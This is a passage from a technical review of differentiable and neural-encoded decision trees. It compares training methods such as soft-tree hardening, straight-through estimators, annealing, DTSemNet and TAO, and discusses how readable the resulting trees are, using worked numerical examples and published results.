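where x and y describe the pendulum's angle and v is its angular velocity. On one side of the test, nine coefficients are fixed numbers. On the other side, two of them are themselves linear functions of x, y and v. The program fits in a few lines and works well, but it is hard to put into words.

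They also trained actors with six hidden units on eight control problems. On five of the eight, these actors earned a higher average reward than π-PRL, which trains a soft tree directly. The network also takes less computation to train, because the computation needed to evaluate π-PRL's tree grows exponentially with its depth. A full tree for six units has 63 tests and 64 leaves.

With 32 units, the average reward on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah rose from 7,741 to 11,428, but on Swimmer it fell from 366 to 271. Over 100 episodes, the 32-unit actors used between about 190 and 5,000 different patterns, depending on the problem. Orfanos and Lelis describe the pruned trees as 8 to 12 levels deep, but they calculate this as the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns, which is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree with that many leaves. If the actual tree is unbalanced, its longest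 path is longer. They also say that they assumed oblique trees are interpretable and did not evaluate how interpretable their policies are.

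## Training an encoded tree by gradient descent

A network that exactly encodes a hard tree makes the same decisions as the tree, so its error rate is also piecewise constant and gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Training the network requires either replacing the tree with a smoother function or getting a gradient another way. It matters to anyone reading the finished tree whether training improved that tree or only a similar function.

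### Soft trees and hardening

The oldest approach replaces each hard test with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to work by Suárez and Lutsko in 1999. At a test with value z, the right branch gets weight σ(αz) and the left branch gets 1 − σ(αz), where α sets the sharpness. The tree outputs a weighted average of its leaf values, and each leaf's weight is the product of the branch weights along its path. Moving any test's boundary shifts some weight between leaves, so every test gets a gradient.

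Gradient descent trains the soft tree. Replacing each sigmoid with a threshold then hardens it into a readable model. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) calls this step "freezing" and notes that the resulting oblique tree has the same depth and number of nodes as the soft one. But the two trees compute different functions and can even assign the same input to different classes.

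In the running example, the input (4, 3.1) gives test values of 1, 1.1 and −0.1, so the hard tree selects leaf C and predicts class 0. With α = 1, the soft tree gives leaves A to D weights of 0.07, 0.20, 0.38 and 0.35. C has the largest weight, but B and D both belong to class 1 and have a combined weight of 0.55, so the soft tree predicts class 1. If the correct label is 1, the tree classifies this input correctly during training but misclassifies it after hardening.

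The problem gets worse with depth. If each of ten tests sends an input the right way with weight 0.9, the leaf at the end has a weight of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and other leaves supply the remaining 65% of the output. Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, attribute a loss of accuracy in deep trees to this accumulation across tests.

A larger α brings the soft tree closer to the hard one but also removes the gradient. The table shows this for the input (4, 3.1). The output is the total weight of the class 1 leaves, and the slopes are the sizes of its derivatives with respect to the values of T0 and T2.

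| α | Output | Slope for T0 | Slope for T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.005 |

At α = 100, which corresponds to the bridge study's example temperature of 0.01, the soft and hard trees agree almost perfectly. But the root test, whose value is 1, no longer gets a usable gradient from this input.

Training can also change a test's sharpness while α stays fixed, since multiplying the test's weights and bias by 10 has the same effect as multiplying α by 10. But training will not necessarily make the tests sharper, because gradient descent will keep a blend of several leaves if it fits the data better than any single leaf.

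Panda and colleagues measured how much accuracy adaptive neural trees, which use small neural networks as tests, lose when they are hardened. Over ten runs, average accuracy fell from 88.2% to 83.7% on the SatImages data, from 84.2% to 76.4% on SensIT and from 91.1% to 87.9% on Letter. It did not fall on Protein or MNIST. The MNIST trees had only about two decision nodes on average, so there was little routing to harden.

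The damage varies between runs, which these averages don't show. On SatImages, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.6 to 13.5 points. One run losing about 44 points while the other nine lost nothing would produce roughly these figures. Hardening may therefore be harmless in most runs but cause large losses in a few, so one should always test the hardened tree itself.

Some methods also make the tests axis-aligned. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each test. This can change a tree drastically. For example, the two features in T2 have weights of equal size. If we break the tie by keeping x1, along with the bias, T2 becomes x1 − 1. This is positive for every input with x1 > 3, so no input can reach leaf C any more.

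### Straight-through estimators

A straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the hard test in the forward pass, which computes the output. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the test's zero slope with the slope of another function.

Karthikeyan and colleagues use this method in Dense Gradient Trees (DGT), which encode an oblique tree with sign units. According to Panda and colleagues, each test in DGT outputs 0 or 1 in the forward pass, while the backward pass uses a differentiable approximation, such as a piecewise linear function. Because the forward pass already computes the hard tree, the tree does not need to be hardened after training.

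Suppose the input (5, 1) has label 0. The example tree sends it to leaf D and outputs 1, so the squared error is 1. Let s be the outcome of the root test x1 − c, with c = 3. If s were 0, the input would go to leaf A and the output would be 0, so the output equals s and the derivative of the squared error with respect to s is 2. The true derivative of s with respect to c is zero, but if the estimator uses a slope of 1 for the test, the estimated derivative of the error with respect to c is −2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent then raises c from 3 to 3.2.

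The error is still 1 after this step and stays there until c reaches 5. Here the invented gradient eventually moves the boundary to the right place, but it doesn't depend on how far the boundary must move, and it would be the same if x1 were 500. An estimator based on a ramp that levels off avoids this, but then distant inputs have no effect on the boundary. Over a whole data set, many of these gradients are added together, and following their sum does not necessarily lower the error.

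Training with a straight-through estimator (STE) differs from training a soft tree because the gradient for one test depends on the hard outcomes of the other tests, not on fractional weights. Training measures the deployed tree's error, but the updates do not follow the gradient of that error or, in general, of a soft tree's error.

### Annealing

Annealing starts with a soft function and gradually hardens it during training. Lee and Jaakkola did this in locally constant networks by gradually turning smooth units into ReLU units. Mao and colleagues apply it to the softmin that replaces argmin in their ReLU+Argmin tree. They first train with a small α, then start a new run from the result with a larger α, and repeat. Mao and Cao had used the same scheme with sigmoids. The early runs can still change the root test, and the later runs bring the function closer to the hard tree.

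Each leaf's weight in the softmin is proportional to e^(−αU), where U is its violation. At (4, 3.1), leaves A to D have violations of 2.1, 1, 0 and 0.1. With α = 1, the class 1 leaves together get a weight of 0.53, so the softmin predicts the wrong class, as the sigmoid tree did. With α = 10, their weight falls to 0.27. The ReLU part of the method is exact, but the gradients still come from a function that averages over leaves.

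The last run uses a finite α, so the trained function still differs somewhat from the deployed tree. If the smallest test value on the selected path is m, the second-best leaf has e^(−αm) times the weight of the best one. For α = 100, this ratio is 0.00005 when m = 0.1 and 0.37 when m = 0.01. Annealing therefore confines the difference to inputs near a boundary.

*Learning Binary Decision Trees by Argmin Differentiation* (2020) writes the choice of tree as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It then lets those variables vary continuously and differentiates through the solution of this relaxed problem, so the gradient again comes from a relaxed version of the tree.

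Mao and colleagues compared their method with DGT and a soft tree at fixed depths on regression data sets. The table gives R², the percentage of the variation in the target that a model explains.

| Depth | Soft tree, test | DGT, test | ReLU+Argmin, test | ReLU+Argmin, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.9 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 75.2 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 90.9 |
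| 12 | 72.5 | no result | 73.1 | 96.4 |

At depth 8, the annealed tree explains 90.9% of the variation in the training data, against 82.0% for DGT. But DGT does better on new data at that depth, and the annealed tree gets worse there as it grows deeper. Mao and colleagues list inadequate regularisation (too little protection against overfitting) among their method's limitations. Annealing was much faster, however, taking 603 seconds at depth 8 against 4,049 for DGT.

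### Ordinary gradients through leaf scores

DTSemNet's leaf scores change continuously with the weights, so for classification one can train it like any other neural classifier, without soft tests or a surrogate gradient. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability after a softmax over the class scores.

For the earlier input (5, 1) with label 0, class 0 has a score of 4 and class 1 has a score of 6, so the loss is ln(1 + e²), or 2.13. If we raise the root's threshold from 3 to 3.1, the input takes the same path and gets the same wrong class, but the loss falls to 2.04. This change in the loss now gives gradient descent a direction in which to move the threshold.

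The softmax cancels the part of the score that all leaves share, so the loss depends only on the violations of the best leaf in each class. For (5, 1), those leaves are A, which fails only at T0, and D, which has no violations, so the update changes only T0. If the label were 1, the update would move T0 the other way and increase D's lead over A.

Panda and colleagues call this training "approximation-free", meaning that the same function computes the output and supplies the gradient. This is true for the classifier. As a result, if the hard tree misclassifies an input, the correct class does not have the highest score, so its share is at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper limit on the hard tree's error rate on the same data.

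A soft tree offers no such guarantee about its hardened version. At (4, 3.1) with label 1, the soft tree above has a loss of 0.60, but the hardened tree misclassifies the input. DTSemNet gives class 0 a score of 2.2 and class 1 a score of 2.1, so it predicts class 0, as the hard tree does.

However, cross-entropy is still a stand-in for the error rate, whose derivative remains zero almost everywhere. Multiplying T0 by 10, for instance, changes no decision of the example tree, but it cuts the loss for the input (5, 1) with label 1 from 0.13 to 0.05. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by enlarging weights without improving the tree. It can also lower the loss by making a few large errors less severe, even if this adds a narrow one. DTSemNet avoids approximating the tree itself, but it shares this limitation of the objective with every neural classifier.

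### DTSemNet compared with DGT

Panda and colleagues compared the two methods on eight larger classification datasets, with the same tree depth for both and ten runs per dataset. They took the DGT figures from the paper by Karthikeyan and colleagues, but also ran DGT themselves on four datasets. The table shows the percentage of test examples that each tree classified correctly.

| Data set | Depth | DTSemNet | DGT, published | DGT, rerun |
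|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 4 | 68.60 | 67.80 | – |
| SatImages | 6 | 87.55 | 86.64 | 86.08 |
| Segment | 8 | 96.10 | 95.86 | – |
| Pendigits | 8 | 97.02 | 96.36 | – |
| Connect4 | 8 | 82.03 | 79.52 | 80.06 |
| MNIST | 8 | 96.16 | 94.00 | 94.37 |
| SensIT | 10 | 84.29 | 83.67 | – |
| Letter | 10 | 89.19 | 86.13 | 84.52 |

DTSemNet is ahead on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In the reruns, its lead is smaller on MNIST and Connect4 and larger on SatImages and Letter. DTSemNet therefore leads with or without the results taken from other papers, although the size of its lead changes.

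DTSemNet's advantage over DGT on Letter and MNIST seems to come from finding weights that fit the training data better, as one would expect from a more accurate gradient. On Letter, DTSemNet classified 95.0% of the training examples correctly, against 89.8% for DGT, and on MNIST 98.8% against 96.9%. Its accuracy dropped slightly more than DGT's between training and test data on both sets. On Connect4, however, about half of its advantage came from a smaller drop.

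The experiment cannot show that the STE alone causes the accuracy gap, because the two models differ in both architecture and gradient. DGT uses sign units, while DTSemNet uses ReLU scores. Panda and colleagues also plotted how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. DTSemNet's loss surface was flatter on SatImages and MNIST but not on Connect4 or Letter. Letter has the largest accuracy gap, so a flatter surface cannot explain the gaps in general.

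On 14 smaller datasets with trees of depth 4 or less, the average difference was about one point, with four ties. The gap was wider in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on data that its own decisions generate. In a simulated lunar lander with four possible actions, DTSemNet earned an average reward of 252.5 and DGT 183.6, though these averages come from only five trained policies per method. Panda and colleagues suggest that errors in the gradient may accumulate over the many training steps in reinforcement learning.

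### Regression and the choice of one leaf

A regression tree must return a number from the selected leaf, so its loss can't be computed from the leaf scores alone. The hard selector turns those scores into a list with a 1 for the selected leaf and a 0 for every other leaf. A small change in the scores leaves this list unchanged, so the selected leaf's model gets a gradient but the tests don't.

The 2024 version of DTSemNet used an STE at this point, which treats the list as if it were the scores themselves in the backward pass. In the earlier regression example, the leaf models for A to D predict 1, 4, 5 and 6 at (5, 1). The tree selects D and predicts 6. If the correct value is 4, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2(6 − 4) = 4. The STE multiplies this derivative by each leaf's value, which gives 4, 16, 20 and 24.

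Gradient descent lowers D's score the most and A's the least, which favours A. But the correct value is 4, which B predicts exactly, and A's prediction of 1 is further from it than D's 6. The STE uses only the fact that the prediction was too high, so it favours the leaf with the lowest value.

Panda and colleagues point to two further problems. First, all the leaf models influence the update of the tests, even those far from the leaf the input reached. Second, only the selected leaf's model learns from the input. If the tests later send that input to another leaf, the model there does badly because it has not been trained on it, so the next updates tend to send the input back. As a result, a few leaves end up with most of the data.

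Their 2026 method, Top-k selection, borrows from mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. It works as follows:

1. Keep the four leaves with the highest scores and ignore the rest.
2. Turn the four scores into weights with a softmax, and predict the weighted average of the four leaf models.
3. Train the tests and the leaf models together on the error of this average, and gradually reduce the number of leaves.
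4. When only one leaf is left, freeze the tests and refit the leaf models. First fit each model to the inputs for which its leaf ranks first or second, then only to those that actually reach it.

The tests have to be frozen in the last step because a softmax over a single score always returns 1, so its gradient is again zero.

For each number of leaves from four down to two, the forward and backward passes use the same function, so Panda and colleagues call this procedure approximation-free as well. The claim is weaker here than for classification because the deployed tree uses one leaf, but its tests are trained only with gradients from averages over two or more leaves.

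In the example, keeping two leaves at (5, 1) makes the prediction a weighted average of D's 6 and A's 1. Weights of 60% for D and 40% for A give zero error, since 0.6 · 6 + 0.4 · 1 = 4, but the hard tree would still send the input to D and predict 6. This is the hardening problem of soft trees on a smaller scale. The final refit addresses it by adjusting D's model to the inputs that D alone must handle.

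Top-k selection did better than the STE. The table shows the average error over ten runs for five of the 15 regression datasets, including the three with the largest differences. The version of DGT used here has linear models in its leaves, like DTSemNet, and uses an STE at every test.

| Data set | DGT, linear leaves | DTSemNet with one STE | DTSemNet with Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTSlice | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
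| Pol | 8.03 | 7.62 | 6.61 |
| Comp-Active | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Abalone | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| YearPred | 9.02 | 8.99 | 8.99 |

Top-k had a lower error than the STE on 11 of the 15 datasets, tied on three and was slightly worse on one. Most of the differences were only a few percent, so the evidence for Top-k comes largely from CTSlice and Pol.

To find the cause, Panda and colleagues generated 30,000 examples from a random tree of depth 5, then trained a copy of that tree to recover the two weights of its root test, with everything else fixed. With top-k over two leaves, the weights moved steadily towards the correct values, while with the STE they settled on worse ones. All the leaf models were already correct, so this failure came from the gradient for the test, though the experiment used only one starting point.

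In the second experiment, on CTSlice, 20 of the 32 leaves received more than 180 training examples after training with Top-k, compared with 8 after training with the STE. A hybrid that selected four leaves but updated only the best leaf's model had 15 such leaves. Updating several models therefore explains part of the difference, and the way the STE updates the tests explains the rest. These counts come from one random seed. The errors in the table may also be partly due to the refit in the last step, whose effect the experiment did not isolate.

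A tree that uses more of its leaves is usually more accurate but gives a person more to read. The STE tree on CTSlice was close to an 8-leaf tree in practice, and its error was a third higher.

### Training all the weights of a converted tree

All the methods so far keep the fixed wiring that makes the network a tree. Other methods convert a finished tree into a network and then train every weight, so the final model need not be a tree. Biau and colleagues did this with random forests, and Wang and colleagues did it with a single tree in TreePIN².

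Whether the trained network is still a decision tree depends on which weights have changed. In every row of the table except the last, hard units are put back after training.

| Change during training | Result |
|---|---|
| A test gains weights on more features | Still a tree, but oblique |
| The output weights change | Still a tree, with new answers in its leaves |
| The two outcomes of a test get separate boundaries | No longer a single test |
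| The weights between tests and leaves change a lot | No longer a set of paths |
| The smooth units stay in the deployed model | A blend of leaves, like a soft tree |

The third row applies to TreePIN² because it uses two sigmoid units per test, one for each branch, and trains them separately. Suppose the root's left unit learns the condition x1 < 3.2 and its right unit learns x1 > 2.9. An input with x1 = 3 then counts as on both sides of the root. If the boundaries had moved the other way, the input could have counted as on neither side.

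Small changes to the wiring don't affect a leaf unit's output. In the sign-unit encoding, the unit receives ½ when every test on its path comes out as required and at most −3/2 otherwise, so its output stays the same as long as the absolute values of the changes to its incoming weights and bias add up to less than ½. Larger changes can make the output wrong. In the example, leaf D fires if u0 + u2 − 1.5 is positive. If training turns this into 2u0 + 0.3u2 − 1.5, D fires whenever T0 is positive, regardless of T2. At (4, 3.1), both C and D would then fire, so there would be no single path to read.

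TreePIN² makes most of these changes. It trains even the weights that start at zero, so tests can use more features and leaf units can respond to tests outside their original paths. It also keeps the sigmoids. Sigmoids in the first layer would make the later tests curved, so the exact conversion from ReLU network to oblique tree is not available either.

The initial sharpness of those sigmoids matters for the same reason as in soft trees. Wang and colleagues set it separately for each test, based on how far the training examples typically are from the threshold. If that distance is 0.5 and the sigmoid should reach 0.95 there, the slope must be ln(0.95/0.05)/0.5, or about 5.9. They set a higher target value for tests that have more examples and reduce impurity more. They then multiply all the slopes by a common factor to keep the soft predictions close to those of the source tree.

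The network started worse than its source tree on most tasks, but after 50 passes through the training data it did better on 11 of 12. Wang and colleagues also compared TreePIN² with five other ways of initialising a network, using the same layer sizes and 20 data splits. It had the best or joint best average on ten tasks. On Airfoil, for example, its error was 2.12 decibels, compared with 2.69 for the best alternative.

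Some of this advantage may come from the short training, which favours a good starting point. On the Wine data, TreePIN² scored 96.8 on a measure that averages performance over the classes, while the best alternative scored 81.4. The standard Wine set has only 178 examples, so with batches of 128 the networks made at most about 100 updates. On Diabetes, TreePIN² had the highest error of the six methods, at 65.4 against 53.8 for the best. These results all come from validation data, and Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the methods on the test sets they had reserved.

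## What keeps an encoded tree readable

Marton gives an example of a tree that almost anyone can read. It classifies credit applications in simulated bank data. The first test is whether the customer already has a loan with the bank. If so, the tree rejects the application. Otherwise, it rejects the application if the customer's balance is below 10,354.5. Customers with a higher balance get credit if they are older than 26.5.

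Several properties make this tree readable. Each customer follows one path, no path has more than three tests, and there are only four leaves. Each test uses one feature, a bank clerk knows what all three features mean, and every leaf holds a plain answer. If gradient descent has adjusted the tree in network form, the wiring between tests and leaves must also have stayed fixed, because otherwise the network no longer encodes a tree. An exact encoding preserves these properties but does not create them. A tree can lose most of them without becoming less accurate, and losing them often makes it more accurate.

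### What goes wrong without each condition

Without hard routing, every decision involves the whole model. A soft version of the credit tree would let age influence the answer for someone who already has a loan, although the hard tree never tests that person's age. For this reason, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call soft trees black boxes in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*.

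*Editable XAI* shows what happens when training changes the wiring. Its software can improve a user-written tree in two ways. The more cautious one trains only the thresholds and leaves the rest of the tree as the user wrote it. The other trains every weight in the network, including those of spare units that start at zero. The result is generally no longer a tree, so the software uses CART to fit a new tree to the network's predictions and shows the user that tree instead. In the user study described below, the displayed trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases, so someone who read such a tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network in about 3%.

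The tests themselves must also be simple. The adaptive neural trees discussed earlier reached 98.1% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 96.2% for DTSemNet. They have only about two decision nodes on average, but each node is a convolutional layer, and Panda and colleagues point out that such nodes give up the simplicity of a linear test.

Leaves can be as hard to read as tests. For the CTSlice data, which have 384 features, Panda and colleagues use trees of height 5 with a linear model in each leaf. A full tree of that height has 11,935 numbers in its 31 tests and 12,320 in its 32 leaves, so the leaves hold more than half of the model's numbers. Constant leaves are much easier to read, but they can lower performance. On two simulated control tasks, replacing linear leaves with constant ones reduced DGT's average reward from 268 to 132 on one and from 245 to 78 on the other.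 The training method was the same, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the leaves.

### How much there is to read

The table counts the weights and biases in full trees for five of the settings in which Panda and colleagues trained DTSemNet. It does not count the class labels in the leaves.

| Data set | Features | Height | Tests | Numbers in all tests | Numbers on one path |
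|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Scale | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 4 | 15 | 255 | 68 |
| Protein | 357 | 4 | 15 | 5,370 | 1,432 |
| Letter | 16 | 10 | 1,023 | 17,391 | 170 |
| MNIST | 780 | 8 | 255 | 199,155 | 6,248 |

The Letter tree has three times as many numbers as the Protein tree, but following one of its decisions takes about an eighth as much reading. Extra depth mainly makes a tree harder to read as a whole, while extra features in each test also make every path harder to follow.

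On MNIST, a single decision involves eight tests, each comparing a weighted sum of 780 pixels with a threshold. That makes 6,248 numbers, more than anyone would read to find out why the model took a digit for a 7. Some tests on a path may be redundant for a given decision, but each remaining test still uses 780 pixels. An axis-aligned tree of the same shape needs only a feature and a threshold for each test, or 16 numbers on a path and 510 in the whole tree.

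Oblique tests are not always harder to read, though. The Balance Scale data give the weight and its distance from the centre on each arm of a scale. DTSemNet classified 90.2% of the test examples correctly with a tree of height 2, while the best axis-aligned tree in the same comparison reached 77.8% at height 4. A full axis-aligned tree of that height has 30 numbers, twice as many as the oblique tree. A test such as "left weight plus left distance is greater than right weight plus right distance" fits in a sentence even though it uses all four features.

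### Holding each test to one feature

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep weights at zero, so a tree that starts with single-feature tests will usually drift towards oblique tests, which combine several features. To prevent this, the training method has to choose one feature for each test. That choice is discrete, so, like a hard threshold, it has no useful derivative.

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *GradTree*, give each node two lists with one entry per feature. The first list holds scores for choosing the feature, and the second holds a threshold for each feature. The node then computes its outcome in three steps:

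1. A function called entmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Unlike softmax, it can make some of them exactly zero.
2. A hardmax replaces the largest weight with 1 and all the others with 0.
3. The node compares the chosen feature with that feature's own threshold, using a sigmoid whose output it rounds to 0 or 1.

In an example by Marton and colleagues, a node has scores of 1.3, 0.2 and 0.3 and thresholds of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The first feature has the highest score, so the node tests whether that feature is at least 2.0. The backward pass skips the hardmax and the rounding, as in other straight-through estimators. A feature that still has some weight after the first step can therefore rise in score and eventually replace the chosen one.

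The separate thresholds matter because a good threshold for one feature is usually meaningless for another. If a node in the credit tree switched from age to balance, a threshold of 26.5 would be useless. With separate thresholds, a node that switches to balance during training still has its old age threshold if it switches back. After training, each node needs only its chosen feature and that feature's threshold.

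Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, instead use Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), whose nodes keep a full set of oblique weights. Training repeatedly converts each node into a hard test of one feature by keeping the feature with the largest absolute weight, dropping the others and replacing the sigmoid with a step. The gradient again comes from a straight-through estimator.

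Converting the tree repeatedly during training avoids the mismatch that comes from hardening it only afterward, because performance is measured on the converted tree. It also allows the choice of feature to be learned.

However, the rule of keeping the largest weight depends on the features' units. Suppose that in one test, balance has a weight of 0.001 per dollar and age has a weight of 0.1 per year. For a 30-year-old with 10,000 dollars, balance contributes 10 to the sum and age contributes 3, but the rule keeps age. The features should therefore be on comparable scales, especially if the conversion happens only at the end.

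ICCTs can limit their leaves in the same way. In a tree that Paleja and colleagues draw for a simulated lunar lander, each test and each linear formula that sets a thruster uses only one feature. A one-feature formula is a compromise between a constant leaf and a full linear model. An earlier paper on the method, *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), acknowledges that very deep trees can still be hard to understand.

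*Deep Neural Decision Trees* (2018), by Yang, Morillo and Hospedales, divides every feature into bins instead of choosing which features to use, and makes every combination of bins a leaf. The network combines the bins with a Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one list by each entry of the next. Suppose x1 has a cut at 3 and x2 has a cut at 2. The input (5, 1) falls in the upper bin of x1 and the lower bin of x2, which gives the lists (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their product is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the input belongs to the third of four leaves.

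Each cut uses a single feature, but every added feature multiplies the number of leaves. With one cut per feature, 12 features give 4,096 leaves and 20 give over a million. With two cuts per feature, 12 features give 531,441. Most leaves may be empty, and the paper notes that the number of non-empty ones grows much more slowly, but the network still has to compute them all. For data with more features, the paper's approach is to train several trees on random subsets of the features. It calls the resulting forest uninterpretable.

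The grid also wastes cuts, because each one runs through the whole input space. It cannot cut x2 at 2 only where x1 is below 3, as the running example does. The binning is also soft, so an input can belong partly to several leaves.

Marton and colleagues compared the two gradient methods with CART on 22 two-class data sets. They used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 falls with both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. Deep Neural Decision Trees could handle only the nine data sets with at most 12 features. On those nine, the average scores were 0.798 for GradTree, 0.777 for CART and 0.764 for Deep Neural Decision Trees. On all 22, GradTree averaged 0.771 and CART 0.755.

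Gradient descent can therefore train single-feature tests at least as well as greedy splitting does. Every tree in the comparison was axis-aligned, so these scores don't show how much restricting each test to one feature lowers performance.

### The price of single-feature tests

Panda and colleagues provide a rough estimate of that loss of accuracy. On 14 data sets, they compared DTSemNet with axis-aligned trees from CART and from CRO-DT, an evolutionary search, using the best height up to 4 for each method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the data sets.

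| Data set | DTSemNet (oblique) | Better of the two axis-aligned trees |
|---|---|---|
| Optical Recognition | 93.3 | 65.2 |
| Dry Bean | 91.4 | 80.5 |
| Sonar | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Car Evaluation | 93.3 | 86.1 |
| Wine Quality White | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| Blood Transfusion | 78.5 | 77.1 |

Across all 14 data sets, the oblique trees were ahead by about 6 points on average, but the gap was less than 3 points on eight of the data sets. A few data sets account for most of the difference. The largest gap is on Optical Recognition, where the task is to tell ten digits apart using 64 features. An axis-aligned path of four tests can use at most four of those features, whereas a single oblique test can use all of them.

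Some of the gap probably comes from the training methods, since DTSemNet adjusts all its tests together and CART picks them one by one. The cap on height also puts axis-aligned trees at a disadvantage, because it limits their ability to make up for simple tests by using more of them.

More capable leaves can also reduce the loss in performance. On the lunar lander with fixed actions, ICCT's average reward was −85 and DTSemNet's was 252.5. With continuous thruster settings, where the leaves of both trees hold linear models, ICCT averaged 255.6 and DTSemNet averaged 282.5.

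### Tests with a few features

A sparse oblique tree is a compromise between tests that use one feature and tests that use all of them. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán train such trees with Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which minimises the loss plus a penalty on the weights:

E = Σₙ lossₙ + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

Here n runs over the training examples and i over the tests, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in test i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as a large one, so many weights end up at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would mostly just shrink them.

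TAO starts with a tree of fixed shape and trains it without sending a gradient through it. It improves one level at a time, from the bottom up, while the other levels stay as they are. At each test, it finds which branch would give each arriving example the lower loss, then fits a sparse linear classifier to predict that branch. Each leaf takes the most common class among its examples. If the sparsity penalty removes every weight from a test, that test sends all inputs the same way, and TAO deletes it. One can still encode the finished tree as a network, but training doesn't require it.

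The standard penalty tends to leave the root with the most nonzero weights. The loss at a node adds up over the examples that reach it, but the penalty does not grow with their number. If 60,000 examples reach the root and 6,000 reach a lower test, the penalty per example is ten times weaker at the root. The root is also the worst place for a dense test, because every path goes through it.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore multiply each test's penalty by Nᵢ^α, where Nᵢ is the number of examples that reach test i. Setting α to 0 gives standard TAO, and setting it to 1 makes the penalty per example the same at every test. They tried this on Fashion MNIST, which contains small images of clothing in ten classes. Each tree took as input 400 numbers that a convolutional network computed from an image.

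| λ | α | Weights at the root | Non-zero parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.25 | 341 | 1,701 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 253 | 1,606 | 12.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 122 | 1,298 | 11.7% |

Among these three trees, those with sparser roots also had fewer parameters overall and lower error, but three selected trees are not enough to establish a general rule. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also mention a tree with only about 220 non-zero parameters but do not give its exact error.

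They then trained axis-aligned trees on the same 400 numbers. The best one from TAO had an error of 21.8% and 4,400 nodes, and the best one from CART had an error of 23.4% and 5,567 nodes. The best sparse oblique tree has 23 nodes. Since TAO trained both the oblique tree and the better axis-aligned one, this comparison is cleaner than the one with DTSemNet. Limiting each test to one feature made the tests easier to read, but it added about ten points to the error and made the tree almost 200 times as large, which is too large to read as a whole.

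The result may not carry over to ordinary tables of data, where a single column, such as age or blood pressure, is often informative by itself. The network learned its 400 numbers as inputs to a layer that takes weighted sums of them, so training did not require any one number to be informative alone.

The tests are sparse only in a relative sense, since the best tree still uses an average of 117 weights per test. A sneaker passes through four tests with 122, 143, 148 and 32 weights, so following that decision means reading 445 weights.

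### A readable tree over unreadable features

The network in this experiment was LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Its convolutional layers turn an image into 400 activations (the outputs of individual units), and its fully connected layers turn those into a class. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán kept the convolutional layers and replaced the rest with the tree, which they had trained to copy the network's predictions. The tree's 1,298 parameters replaced 59,134, and the error rose by only about one percentage point.

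The tree shows how the last stage of the model uses the activations. The test that separates sneakers from the few bags that reach it uses 32 activations, while the test that separates coats from shirts uses 193, presumably because coats and shirts look more alike. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also used the tree's weights to decide which activations to set to zero in the original network, which could then recognise only certain classes. This is good evidence that the activations used by the tree also affect the network's output.

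The activations are harder to interpret. Each one depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field, so one can map which parts of the image a test uses. The test for sneakers and bags puts large weights on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has empty space. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán took a bag that the network had classified as a shoe and drew in the missing corner. Both the network and the tree then classified it correctly.

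The edited image supports their reading, but it is only one image. A receptive field shows where the evidence is but not what it is, since the same patch could matter because of an edge, a texture or its overall brightness. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán themselves say that the precise meaning of such a feature is hard to understand.

A person can therefore follow the hybrid's decision from the activations to the class, but not from the image to the activations. In Lipton's terms, the tree is closer to simulatable than the layers it replaced, but it is not decomposable, because its inputs have no intuitive meaning. The explanation is also exact only for the hybrid, since the original network makes slightly fewer errors and so must classify some images differently.

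A first stage that produces named quantities avoids much of this problem. In a small electrocardiogram demonstration in *Editable XAI*, existing software measures quantities such as the QRS duration, the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main chambers. A tree tests these measurements to reach a diagnosis. A cardiologist could check both the measurements and the tests, whereas only the network can supply LeNet's activations, and nobody knows what their correct values would be.

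### What people manage to read

We can measure how much there is to read by counting parameters, but we need experiments to find out whether people read it correctly. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people solve classification problems with decision tables, binary trees, single-feature rules and oblique rules. People were faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about classification trees. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question mattered most, which supports judging a tree by its paths as well as by its total size.

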